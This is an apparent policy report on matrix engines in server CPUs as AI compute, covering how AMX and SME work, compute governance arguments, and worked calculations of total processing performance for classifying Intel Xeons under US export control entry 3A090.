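# General-purpose CPUs with matrix engines as unregulated AI compute

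## Matrix engines in CPUs and the rules on AI compute

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's operating system and most of its programs. Data centres use very large numbers of CPUs for websites, databases, accounting and most other computing work. AI models mostly run on other chips, called AI accelerators or AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). In those systems the CPU has a supporting job. One CPU often coordinates the work of four or more AI chips, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

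Newer CPUs can do more AI work themselves because their designers have added matrix engines, circuits inside a core (or shared by several cores) that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. Intel added its matrix engine, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), to its Xeon server CPUs in 2023 with the Sapphire Rapids generation. While CPU designers were adding these engines, the United States put export controls on AI chips, and researchers proposed wider schemes for governing AI through its hardware, mostly with accelerators in mind. Whether server CPUs fall under such rules, and whether it matters if they don't, depends on how matrix engines work and what the rules are for.

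### The arithmetic inside a model

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in large tables, or matrices. To process text, software turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another, with other steps in between. *SMEPilot* (Chen and Chen, 2026), a study of language models on Arm processors, divides the work in a Transformer, the standard design for such models, into matrix multiplications and non-linear operations such as normalisation.

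The non-linear steps are necessary but take little arithmetic. Passing one token through a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes about 16.8 million multiply-and-add steps, one for each weight, while the non-linear function that follows processes only 4,096 outputs. Even at twenty steps per output, the multiplication accounts for more than 99% of the arithmetic (own calculation, for this one matrix). Matrix multiplication is therefore the obvious target for a chip designer who wants to speed up AI.

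A CPU core traditionally has a scalar unit, which handles one pair of numbers per instruction, and a vector unit, which handles a whole row. Intel's AVX-512 vector instructions work on 512-bit registers, each wide enough for 64 numbers of 8 bits. *Bringing AI Everywhere*, an Intel slide deck by Riviera, gives the rates for 8-bit integers. With plain AVX-512, each round of multiplying and adding takes three instructions, and a core averages 85 operations per clock cycle. An addition to AVX-512 called VNNI (Vector Neural Network Instructions) fuses the three instructions into one, which raises the rate to 256, and AMX raises it to 2,048.

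AMX adds two-dimensional registers called tiles. Software loads a block of each matrix into a tile, and one instruction then multiplies two tiles and adds the result to a third. The instruction multiplies each number in a tile by a whole row or column of the other tile, rather than by a single number as a vector instruction would, so the core does far more arithmetic for each number it fetches.

The eightfold gain over VNNI is a theoretical maximum. Intel's *Performance Index*, where the company documents its performance claims, derives the figures from the circuit's peak capability and assumes 100% utilisation. In a small internal Intel test that only multiplied matrices, a pre-production Sapphire Rapids chip was about 7.8 times faster with AMX than with VNNI. Running a real model also involves non-linear steps and waiting for memory, so the gain should be smaller.

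Processors that use Arm's instruction set have a counterpart, the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). Its basic operation is the outer product. The engine multiplies every element of one vector by every element of another and adds the resulting grid to a store called the ZA array. Chip designers may choose any of five vector lengths from 128 to 2,048 bits, and Arm says throughput grows with the square of that length (Xiu 2024). With 512-bit vectors of 32-bit numbers, loading two vectors supplies the inputs for 256 multiplications. Apple's M4 was the first publicly available chip with reported SME support, and phone chips from MediaTek and Qualcomm followed. Among server CPUs, Chen and Chen name newer versions of Huawei's Kunpeng 920. SME defines the instructions and leaves the circuit design to the chipmaker, so chips that support it can differ widely in speed.

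### Why CPU makers add them

Running AI on the CPU avoids moving data to a separate accelerator, which takes time. CSET says this delay matters most when a user is waiting for an answer. Code that hands work to an accelerator is also harder to write. GPUs have been scarce, and CSET reports that the South Korean cloud provider Naver is replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for certain AI applications. Many machines also have no GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions*.

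Matrix engines will probably become common in CPUs. Intel and AMD, the main designers of x86 processors, have agreed on a common set of matrix instructions called ACE, which AMD (2025) describes as a standard for devices from laptops to data centre servers. The market for such chips may also grow fast. AMD (2026) forecasts that annual spending on data centre CPUs will rise from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030, though AMD sells these chips and so has an incentive to be optimistic.

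Estimates of how much chip area a matrix engine needs vary. XPU.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) puts an AMX unit at 12% of total CPU area. *CUTEv2* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller design from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The unit has a peak performance close to that of one AMX core and takes up 0.53 square millimetres on a 14-nanometre process, which is several generations old. Sixty-four such units would take up about 34 square millimetres (own arithmetic, excluding the surrounding cores, caches and wiring). The team tested its design in simulation, so the performance of a finished chip is unknown, but the circuit does not seem to need the newest factories.

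### Number formats and peak speed

The rates above depend on how many bits each number occupies. Scientific software often uses FP32, a 32-bit format for numbers with fractions. BF16 uses half as many bits. It has the same number of exponent bits as FP32, so it keeps the same range but is less precise. INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values, so software has to rescale a model's weights to fit. The hardware processes narrower numbers faster. An AMX core can do 1,024 operations per cycle in BF16 and 2,048 in INT8. Intel (2022) considers BF16 accurate enough for most training, and Intel lists INT8 for inference only.

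Peak speed is the number of operations each core performs per cycle, times the number of cores, times the clock speed. The usual unit is TOPS, trillions of operations per second, where one multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Ye and colleagues give 4.6 TOPS in INT8 for a single core of Intel's Xeon 8580 at 2.3 gigahertz. US export controls use a measure called total processing performance, which is peak TOPS multiplied by the bit length of the numbers.

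According to CSET, calculations of peak speed assume proper cooling, all data already in the registers, no memory bottleneck, and no operation that has to wait for the result of another. Real programs rarely meet all of these conditions. Regulators use peak speed anyway, because anyone with the specifications can calculate it without running the chip.

### Training and inference

Training sets a model's weights by running the model over enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights. Inference is the use of the finished model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, while running one copy of it takes perhaps a few dozen. Across all users, though, inference takes more computing than training. Google, for example, attributed 60% of its machine-learning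 energy use between 2019 and 2021 to inference.

Fine-tuning, a short further round of training that adapts a finished model to some task, falls between inference and training a new model. Riviera's slides report that one server with two Xeons fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, in about three hours. That is a vendor's result on a model that was already small at the time. CSET knew of CPUs being used mainly for inference, not for training new models.

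Matrix engines speed up some phases of inference more than others. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, in which each weight serves many tokens and the processor does a lot of arithmetic for every number it fetches. The model then writes its answer, usually one token at a time, in a phase called decode. At every decode step, the processor must read large matrices from memory but does little arithmetic on them. Chen and Chen found that SME units alone reached 2.92 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and ordinary cores alone reached 1.85 trillion. Using both together raised throughput to 4.27 trillion, close to the sum, but did not increase the rate at which they could read memory.

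### Why policy acts on compute

Compute governance is policy that influences AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Data, algorithms and trained models can be copied by anyone who has them, whereas chips are physical objects that must be manufactured and can't serve another user while fully occupied. Compute also strongly affects what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues cite evidence that models improve predictably as developers use more compute, and that the amount used for notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to 2023. A government that can monitor and ration compute therefore has some influence over who builds the most capable systems.

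Sastry and colleagues argue that controlling AI compute is feasible because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. Their argument is about data-centre-grade AI chips, and ordinary server CPUs meet these criteria less well.

AI compute built from CPUs is mostly hard to detect. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts, and its owner has few reasons to build it other than AI. A hall of CPU servers is just as visible from outside, but it looks like any other data centre. Even at sites that officials have already found, Sastry and colleagues concede that distinguishing AI work from other work would require monitoring by the operator, which would reduce privacy. This difficulty would be normal at CPU sites.

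CPUs are excludable because whoever holds the machine can deny others the use of it. But a buyer who cannot get server CPUs also cannot run ordinary systems such as a hospital's records. Sellers would lose revenue too. CSET notes that 27% of Intel's 2023 revenue, across all its products, came from China. Sellers could get around these problems by selling the CPU with its matrix engine switched off, an option that accelerators do not offer. Intel did something similar with a vector extension on its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first through microcode (low-level software that the chip loads) and later by physically disabling the circuit. This approach works for future sales but does not affect processors that customers already own.

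CPU compute is still quantifiable, but it takes some extra work. Makers of AI chips commonly publish TOPS, but CPU makers rarely do, so someone has to calculate the figure using either the base clock or a faster boost clock. CSET found no official guidance on which to use. The result measures a CPU's capacity, and most CPUs spend their time on work other than AI, so the total for many CPUs is a poor guide to how much AI work they are doing.

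The supply chain is only partly concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data centre GPU design in 2024. More companies design CPUs. A survey of data centre CPUs for 2026 by SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, covers Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Ampere, Arm and Huawei. Arm supplies the Neoverse designs behind the Amazon, Google and Microsoft chips and Nvidia's Vera, and CSET suggests that controls could target licences for such designs. But China has its own CPU designers, and the 14-nanometre engine from Ye and colleagues suggests that limited access to advanced manufacturing would not reliably stop them from adding matrix engines.

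Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving non-AI chips out of compute governance to protect privacy and the wider economy. They accept the drawback that more and more AI capabilities will become achievable on what they call "ungovernable" compute. Their recommendation relies on AI chips being a small and distinct group. They estimate that data centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022. Matrix engines in CPUs make the group less distinct. How much that matters depends on how many CPUs it takes to match an AI chip. At the 16-bit peak of 990 trillion operations a second that Sastry and colleagues use, one H100 equals about 430 of the Xeon cores described above, or seven CPUs with 64 cores each (own arithmetic, at 2.3 gigahertz and half the INT8 rate).

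CPUs are used in AI mainly to run trained models, which is the use that compute governance handles worst on any hardware. Running a single copy of a model takes so little compute that regulators would struggle to find it, so Sastry and colleagues want rules on development as well as deployment.

### Three meanings of "unregulated"

People who call CPU compute unregulated may have any of three situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

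A CPU falls outside the text of a rule if it is too slow to reach the rule's limits or if the rule's definitions exclude CPUs. An older server CPU without a matrix engine is the typical example under a rule that sets a speed limit for AI chips. Only a change to the rule would cover such a CPU.

A CPU can also fall within a rule's wording without being treated as covered. CSET found this in the chip controls issued in 2022 and expanded in 2023 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS listed the kinds of chip it meant to control and left out general-purpose processors, although it named them in a separate anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time. But the performance limits apply to any chip that exceeds them. CSET calculated that 13 Xeons appeared to need an expedited licence for export to China, and that four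 other processors, three from Tachyum and one from Tesla, might need a full one. BIS had not said whether it intended this, and could settle the matter by clarifying the rule either way.

The remaining possibility is that everyone agrees the rule covers a CPU, but nobody is in a position to notice a breach. BIS requires chip factories to look into any customer's design that combines more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that sits beside the processor. Nearly all advanced AI chips have this memory and very few CPUs do, so a CPU over the limits could pass that check. More legal text would not help much, because catching a breach takes a better warning sign or inspections.

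Export controls can cover a processor in one situation and not in another. If a Xeon exceeds the export limits, the controls as written cover a dealer's shipment of it to China, but not its use in Virginia to run a language model for an American company.

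## Calculating a CPU's total processing performance

A server CPU can only fall under the US limits on AI chips if its total processing performance (TPP) is high enough. Written out in full, the calculation is:

TPP = operations per core per cycle × cores × clock speed (GHz) × bit length ÷ 1,000

Dividing by 1,000 converts billions of operations per second into trillions (TOPS). Intel's Xeon 6980P, for example, has 128 cores and a base clock of 2.0 gigahertz. If each core performs 2,048 operations per cycle on 8-bit integers (INT8), the chip peaks at about 524 TOPS, and multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 4,194. All TPP values for named chips in this section are this report's own calculations.

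CSET used the same method for most of the CPUs in its dataset. A few designers publish a TOPS figure, including Tachyum for its Prodigy chips and Nvidia for its Grace CPU Superchip, and CSET multiplied that figure by the bit length.

### Operations per cycle

Core counts and clock speeds are easy to look up, but the rate per cycle is harder to find. When oleotiger1, a user of Intel's support forum who was considering a Xeon 8480+, asked how to derive it, Intel's staff replied that the company no longer provides figures for floating-point operations per cycle. The 2,048 used above is the AMX rate from Riviera's Intel slides.

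The dimensions of AMX's tiles give the same number. A full tile has 16 rows of 64 bytes, so each row holds 64 numbers in INT8 or 32 in BF16. One tile instruction produces a 16-by-16 grid of results. In INT8, each result is a sum of 64 products, which makes 16,384 multiply-and-add steps, or 32,768 operations. A core can start one such instruction every 16 cycles, so it performs 2,048 operations per cycle. In BF16, each result is a sum of 32 products, so the rate is 1,024.

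The forum user had calculated 4,096 for BF16 by assuming a row of 1,024 bits and squaring the number of values that fit in it. This shortcut leaves out the cycles that a tile multiplication takes. The user also wondered why INT8 was not four times as fast as BF16. Halving the width of the numbers doubles the length of each sum, but the grid of results stays at 16 by 16, so the speed only doubles.

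TPP is the same in INT8 and BF16. Each core performs 2,048 operations per cycle in INT8 and 1,024 in BF16, and multiplying by the bit length gives 16,384 for both (2,048 × 8 and 1,024 × 16). For any Xeon with this version of AMX, TPP is therefore 16.384 × cores × clock speed in gigahertz.

Intel's older vector instructions, AVX-512, follow the same pattern with lower figures. The forum post lists 64 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers and 256 in INT8, and both come to 2,048 when multiplied by the bit length. For each set of instructions, CSET used the format with the highest TPP, or 32-bit numbers if there was a tie. The matrix engine's figure of 16,384 is eight times the AVX-512 figure, so most of a Xeon's TPP comes from the matrix engine. With AMX switched off, the 6980P would have a TPP of about 839 even at 3.2 gigahertz, far below the lowest limit for AI chips.

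### The legal definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines total processing performance (TPP) in technical notes to 3A090, the export-control entry for advanced AI chips. TPP is "2 × 'MacTOPS' × 'bit length of the operation'", summed over all processing units on the integrated circuit. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 follows the usual datasheet convention of counting each multiply-and-add as two operations.

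The legal formula gives the same result as the one above. An AMX core performs 1,024 multiply-and-add steps per cycle in INT8, so a 6980P at 2.0 gigahertz has a MacTOPS of about 262. Doubling that gives 524 TOPS, and multiplying by 8 bits again gives a TPP of 4,194. The notes contain a similar example, in which a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits.

Bit length means the length of the longest input to the multiplication. When AMX multiplies 8-bit integers, the bit length is 8, even though AMX adds up the products as 32-bit integers because the sums would quickly outgrow 8 bits. If a chip multiplied 4-bit weights directly by 16-bit values, the bit length would be 16.

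Where a chip handles several formats with different TPP values, the highest one counts. For chips that can process both sparse and dense matrices, the notes use the dense figure. (A sparse matrix contains many zeros, and some hardware gains speed by skipping them.)

What counts as a processing unit is less clear. A Xeon core contains both a matrix engine and vector units, and the notes do not specify whether to treat them as one unit or add them together. CSET used a single rate per core. There is some reason to add them, since the two kinds of unit worked well together in Chen and Chen's test of an Arm chip. Doing so would raise an AMX Xeon's TPP by an eighth (own arithmetic, assuming both can run at full rate together). This would not push any of the three chips calculated below past another TPP limit, although the 6980P at its base clock would come close, at about 4,719.

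These notes date from October 2023, and BIS has changed the entry since. The 2023 text has paragraphs a and b, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) mentions a paragraph c. Anyone classifying a shipment should check the current wording.

### Three Xeons at two clock speeds

A CPU's base clock is the speed the maker specifies for sustained work, and the chip runs faster when its power and temperature allow. All-core turbo is the highest speed the maker advertises with every core active. Supermicro's *CPU Information* lists the 6980P at 2.0 gigahertz base and 3.2 gigahertz all-core turbo. The values below for the two older chips assume 2.0 gigahertz base and 3.0 gigahertz all-core turbo for the 56-core Xeon 8480+, and 1.9 and 2.9 gigahertz for the 64-core Xeon 8592+. All three rows assume 2,048 INT8 operations per core per cycle.

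| Processor | Cores | Base clock (GHz) | TPP at base clock | All-core turbo (GHz) | TPP at all-core turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8480+ | 56 | 2.0 | 1,835 | 3.0 | 2,752 |
| Xeon 8592+ | 64 | 1.9 | 1,992 | 2.9 | 3,041 |
| Xeon 6980P | 128 | 2.0 | 4,194 | 3.2 | 6,711 |

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, based on the 16-bit speed that Sastry and colleagues give. The 6980P at all-core turbo reaches about 42% of the H100's TPP.

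The TPP limits in the 2023 text are 1,600, 2,400 and 4,800, and the lower two apply only in combination with a minimum performance density. The Xeon 8480+ and 8592+ are below 2,400 at base clock and above it at all-core turbo. The Xeon 6980P is below 4,800 at base clock and above it at all-core turbo, crossing the limit at about 2.29 gigahertz. The choice of clock can therefore change which export rules apply.

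Supermicro lists five processors in the same Intel series, including the 6980P, with 72 to 128 cores. None reaches 4,800 at base clock, but four do at all-core turbo, including the 120-core 6979P at about 6,291 and the two 96-core models at about 5,505 and 5,033. The 72-core 6960P reaches only about 4,483 at all-core turbo and would stay below the limit even at its maximum turbo of 3.9 gigahertz.

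### Which clock to use

The technical notes require MacTOPS to be calculated at its theoretical maximum, which is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure" (presumably a misprint for "a manual or brochure"). An accelerator's brochure usually gives this figure. If a CPU maker publishes no TOPS figure, the exporter has to calculate the theoretical maximum.

CSET uses all-core turbo where the maker advertises it, and the base clock otherwise. It ignores overclocking (running a chip above its advertised speed). Without official guidance, all-core turbo seems to fit the notes best, because the base clock is hard to describe as a maximum when the maker advertises a higher speed for all cores.

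Using the maximum turbo speed would overstate the CPU's TPP. Supermicro lists a maximum turbo of 3.9 gigahertz for the 6980P, which would give a TPP of about 8,179. But TPP adds up the performance of all the processing units, and a CPU reaches its maximum turbo only when some of its cores are idle.

An exporter could still object that all-core turbo overstates what the chip can do with AMX. Matrix instructions keep a large part of each core busy and so use a lot of power, and a chip near its power limit has to slow down. The 6980P is rated at 500 watts, which allows an average of at most about 3.9 watts for each of its 128 cores. The 6960P has the same rated power but only 72 cores, and its all-core turbo is 3.8 gigahertz, which suggests that power is a large part of why the 6980P's is only 3.2. If the 6980P could not run AMX on all its cores at 3.2 gigahertz, then 6,711 would arguably not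 be a theoretical maximum either.

The best evidence on this point would be the maker's table of clock speeds under AMX load. To fall below the limit it exceeds at all-core turbo, each chip would need a fairly large drop from that speed: about 28% for the 6980P, 21% for the 8592+ and 13% for the 8480+ (own arithmetic). A measured slowdown is weaker evidence, because it may reflect the cooling or power settings of one server, and the notes concern theoretical performance. However, the clock under load is the right one to use for estimating how much AI work a CPU really does.

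It makes sense to calculate TPP at both clocks first. If both values are on the same side of every limit, as they would be for a 16-core Xeon, the choice of clock doesn't matter. If they are not, the exporter should record which clock it used and why, or ask BIS.

### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the applicable die area, in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and large processors often combine several in one package. The applicable area covers every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. Practically all advanced processors use such transistors.

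The whole area of such a die counts, including the parts that do no AI arithmetic, so CPUs have a low performance density for their TPP. Much of their silicon holds caches, memory controllers and general-purpose circuits. The 6980P, for example, has 504 megabytes of cache.

According to ServeTheHome's *Welcome Back Intel Xeon 6900P Reasserts Intel Server Leadership*, a review sponsored by Intel, the 6980P has three compute dies and two input/output dies. The compute dies, made on the Intel 3 process, hold the cores and memory controllers. The input/output dies, made on the older Intel 7 process, hold the connections to other processors and devices and some small accelerators for jobs such as compression. Both processes use non-planar transistors, so the natural reading is that all five dies count. The notes don't define "logic die", so someone who wanted a higher density could argue for excluding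 the input/output dies. Any separate memory dies in a package would not count as logic.

Chip areas are harder to find than core counts. Chipmakers sometimes give them in conference talks. Otherwise, they come from firms that take chips apart or journalists who measure photographs of an opened package. An error of 5% in both length and width changes the area by about 10%, which can matter when a chip is near a limit. CSET relied on datasheets and news articles and could not find the area of some chips, so it did not calculate their density.

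When a chip's die area is not reliably known, dividing its TPP by a density limit gives the largest total die area, in square millimetres, at which the chip would still reach that limit (own arithmetic). The 2023 text uses density limits of 1.6, 3.2 and 5.92.

| Processor and clock | TPP | Area for a density of 1.6 | Area for 3.2 | Area for 5.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8592+, base | 1,992 | 1,245 | 623 | 337 |
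| Xeon 8592+, all-core turbo | 3,041 | 1,901 | 950 | 514 |
| Xeon 6980P, base | 4,194 | 2,621 | 1,311 | 708 |
| Xeon 6980P, all-core turbo | 6,711 | 4,194 | 2,097 | 1,134 |

A rough bound on die area is enough to show that the 8592+ exceeds the 1.6 density limit at all-core turbo. The machines that print chips can expose at most about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, or 858 square millimetres, which normally limits the size of a die. If the 8592+ has two dies, their total area is at most 1,716 square millimetres, so its density is at least 1.77. It would reach 3.2 only if the two dies totalled 950 square millimetres or less.

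At all-core turbo, the 6980P's density makes no difference because a TPP of 4,800 or more is enough by itself, but at base clock it does matter. Three compute dies of the largest printable size would total 2,574 square millimetres and give a density of 1.63, just over the 1.6 limit. Adding the two input/output dies could push the area past 2,621 square millimetres and the density below 1.6, but only if the five dies averaged more than 524 square millimetres each. The maximum printable size isn't enough to determine whether they do, but a sourced area for each die would be.

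An H100 has a single logic die, so the same size limit puts its density much higher, at 18 or more. The 8592+ would have to fit all 64 cores and their caches into about 165 square millimetres to match it (own arithmetic).

### Common errors

Most mistakes in this calculation change the result by a factor of two, so a wrong answer can look plausible. The table applies several of them to the 6980P at all-core turbo, where the correct TPP is 6,711 (own arithmetic).

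| Error | Resulting TPP |
|---|---|
| Counting a multiply-and-add as one operation | 3,355 |
| Using the BF16 rate with 8 bits | 3,355 |
| Using the INT8 rate with 16 bits | 13,422 |
| Adding both processors in a two-socket server | 13,422 |
| Counting threads instead of cores | 13,422 |
| Using the 32-bit length of the sums instead of the inputs | 26,844 |

When deriving a rate from the hardware, it is easy to forget that each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. The forum user made this error with an older Xeon, counting the steps correctly but not doubling them, and got 32 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers where Intel's documents gave 64. It is also possible to double twice, because the legal formula begins with a 2 and a published TOPS figure already includes that doubling.

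Formats usually get mixed when someone takes the speed from one document and the bit length from another. A related mistake is to calculate TPP separately for INT8 and BF16 and add the results. The same circuit performs both kinds of multiplication, and it cannot do both at once.

Under 3A090, TPP is calculated per integrated circuit, so the processors in a server are counted separately. Server makers often quote figures for a whole machine, and many Xeon servers hold two processors. Two 8480+ chips at all-core turbo total about 5,505, which would wrongly suggest that the model exceeds 4,800. Dies inside one package are counted together, since the notes use the plural "logic dies" when they define the area of one circuit. TPP is also summed across processors for rules about data centres, such as the limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP that National Law Review reports from the interim rule BIS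 released in November 2026.

Operating systems often report threads as if they were processors. Each core of the 6980P can run two threads, so software shows 256 of them, but both threads share one matrix engine, so counting threads would double the result. The Xeon 6 name also covers processors with smaller, more efficient cores. One that ServeTheHome reviewed has 144 cores, more than the 6980P, but no AMX, so the rate of 2,048 does not apply to it.

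Sparse figures are mainly a problem when comparing a Xeon with an accelerator. AMX has no special mode for sparse matrices, but Nvidia advertises H100 speeds that are twice as high for matrices with zeros in a suitable pattern. Using the sparse figure would make the 6980P appear to have 21% of an H100's TPP instead of 42%.

The export regulations also use measures of speed that do not convert directly into TPP. The anti-terrorism entry that names CPUs, 3A991.p, has a limit of 8 TOPS, with no multiplication by bit length. Two AMX cores at 2.0 gigahertz exceed this limit in INT8. Entries for whole computers use "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops.

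## Deciding whether a server CPU falls under the AI chip controls

US export rules require exporters to classify a product before shipping it. Whether the shipment needs a licence depends on the product's entry on the Commerce Department's list of controlled products, the destination and the customer. Server CPUs with matrix engines are hard to classify. Intel's Xeon 6980P could fall outside the AI chip controls, qualify for a quick notification procedure, or need a full licence for China. The answer depends on which clock speed counts, how large the chip's dies are, and whether the controls cover CPUs at all.

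### The limits in 3A090

Entry 3A090, which covers AI chips, has a stricter tier in paragraph a and a lower one in paragraph b, while paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory. A chip falls under paragraph a or b if it meets either of that paragraph's two conditions. The limits below come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a February 2025 correction that reprints the entry. National Law Review's account of the rule BIS released in November 2026 mentions no change to them.

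| Condition | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The density limits cover slower but compact chips because a buyer could otherwise combine several to match one fast chip. Most CPUs have low density, which helps keep them outside the entry. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 is outside the entry if its density is below 1.6, so a large cache can keep a CPU out by adding die area.

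### The data centre test

Note 2 to the entry exempts a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and it is not "designed or marketed" for use in data centres. Either design or marketing is enough to lose the exemption. The test applies to the product, not the buyer, so a server Xeon used in an engineer's workstation is still a data centre chip. CSET describes the Xeons it found over the limits as data centre CPUs, and it would be hard to argue otherwise for the three Xeons in the worked examples.

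A CPU designed and sold only for workstations would be exempt at a TPP of 3,000 but not at 5,000. The exemption is more doubtful if the maker puts a server die into a workstation product, because the die was designed for data centres, even if the product isn't marketed for them.

### Licence exception NAC

A licence exception lets an exporter ship a controlled product without applying for a licence if the shipment meets certain terms. The most relevant exception here is Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). In the February 2025 text, NAC covers data centre chips in paragraph b, and chips in paragraph a that have a TPP of 4,800 or more but are not for data centres. It does not cover data centre chips in paragraph a, so if a server CPU moves from paragraph b to paragraph a, the exporter has to submit a full licence application instead of a notification.

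NAC originally covered more countries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) narrowed it and moved some destinations to a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). In the regulations, Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile concerns. According to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), NAC applies to Macau and D:5, and to companies headquartered there or with an ultimate parent there. The exporter notifies BIS through its online filing system and waits 25 days, after which BIS confirms whether the exporter can use NAC. ACA applies to D:1 and D:4 and needs no notice. Both exceptions require a written purchase order, and neither permits shipments to embargoed or sanctioned countries such as Cuba, Iran and Russia.

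Licence exception NAC probably survived the November 2026 rule. National Law Review names two exceptions that the rule removed, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance, and NAC is not one of them. But NAC now applies in fewer cases, because most exceptions are unavailable for the five countries the rule added, and a new control on data centres serving Chinese companies allows no exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise. Exporters who want to rely on NAC should check the current regulation.

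### Results for the three Xeons

The table applies these steps to the three Xeons (own arithmetic). It assumes that every density is below 5.92, that the 8592+ has at most two dies and, for now, that 3A090 covers CPUs.

| Processor and clock | TPP | Classification | Position for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8480+, base | 1,835 | Outside, unless its dies total 573 mm² or less | No licence under 3A090 if outside |
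| Xeon 8480+, all-core turbo | 2,752 | Paragraph b if its dies total 1,720 mm² or less, otherwise outside | NAC if in paragraph b |
| Xeon 8592+, base | 1,992 | Outside, unless its dies total 623 mm² or less | No licence under 3A090 if outside |
| Xeon 8592+, all-core turbo | 3,041 | Paragraph b | NAC |
| Xeon 6980P, base | 4,194 | Paragraph b if its dies total 2,621 mm² or less, otherwise outside | NAC if in paragraph b |
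| Xeon 6980P, all-core turbo | 6,711 | Paragraph a | Full licence |

At all-core turbo, the clock that fits BIS's technical notes best, the 8592+ is eligible for NAC and the 6980P needs a full licence.

CSET's results are consistent with this, since the 13 Xeons it flagged appeared to be eligible for NAC. It analysed over 900 AI chip products, including circuit boards and licensed core designs, and focused its checks on those with a TPP of 1,600 or more. For Tachyum's three Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1, which might need a full licence, it used speeds claimed by the designers, not measurements. CSET warns that its table is not a compliance tool.

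The analysis dates from 2024 or the first days of 2025, since it mentions chips that reached volume production in 2024 and describes as current a foundry check that BIS supplemented in mid-January 2025. It put no Xeon in the group needing a full licence, an important result that is now out of date. By CSET's method, the 6980P and three other Xeons on Supermicro's list would now join that group (own calculation).

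### Whether 3A090 covers CPUs at all

The assumption behind the table is open to dispute because Note 3 to 3A090 does not name CPUs among the kinds of chip the entry covers. It lists GPUs, tensor processing units, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision processors, text processors, co-processors and accelerators, adaptive processors, field-programmable devices and application-specific chips. BIS does name CPUs in 3A991.p, the anti-terrorism entry for much slower chips.

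CSET infers from this contrast that BIS either did not intend to control CPUs as AI chips or did not expect them to reach the limits for some years. Applying 3A090 to a Xeon that reaches the limits would go against the purpose of the rule if BIS meant to leave CPUs out, but would be consistent with it if BIS merely thought CPUs were too slow to list. CSET does not choose between these explanations because it thinks the limits apply to CPUs whatever BIS intended.

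The wording gives that view a good deal of support. Paragraphs a and b apply to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", which plainly describes a CPU. Note 3 introduces its list with "include", which normally signals a set of examples. Note 3 also refers the reader to further examples in another entry, which would be odd if the list were complete. An exporter who treats the list as complete still has to explain why a CPU with a matrix engine isn't at least partly an accelerator.

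The best textual argument for leaving CPUs out comes from Note 4, which refers to chips "excluded from ECCN 3A090 under Note 2 or 3" (an ECCN is an entry's code). Note 2 excludes some chips through the data centre test, but Note 3 can only exclude a chip if its list is exhaustive. Either Note 4's drafters thought Note 3 excluded every kind of chip it doesn't name, or they referred to it carelessly.

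BIS also names CPUs explicitly when it intends to control them. Besides 3A991.p, section 744.17 of the regulations restricts general-purpose microprocessors for military users in certain countries. Intel gives the threshold as 5 billion floating-point operations a second, which many of its processors meet. A CPU that falls outside 3A090 may therefore still need a licence if the customer is a foreign military.

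The wording seems to cover server CPUs with matrix engines, but Note 4 leaves some doubt. BIS had not settled the question when CSET wrote, and industry usage doesn't settle it either. SIA (2025), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, listed GPUs, CPUs and application-specific chips as examples of the processing logic in AI accelerators. SIA was giving background in a comment on a different rule and took no position on 3A090, but its list suggests that the industry no longer regards CPUs as obviously separate from AI hardware.

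### The .z entries and Intel's classification

Server CPUs contain circuits for encryption, so their makers usually classify them under the encryption entries, such as 5A992.c for mass-market products, instead of 3A090. Without a further rule, an AI chip could avoid the stricter controls by having an encryption function. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added .z paragraphs to the encryption entries and several others, for products that also meet the criteria for the AI chip controls. A Xeon that fell under those controls would in practice be classified as 5A992.z.

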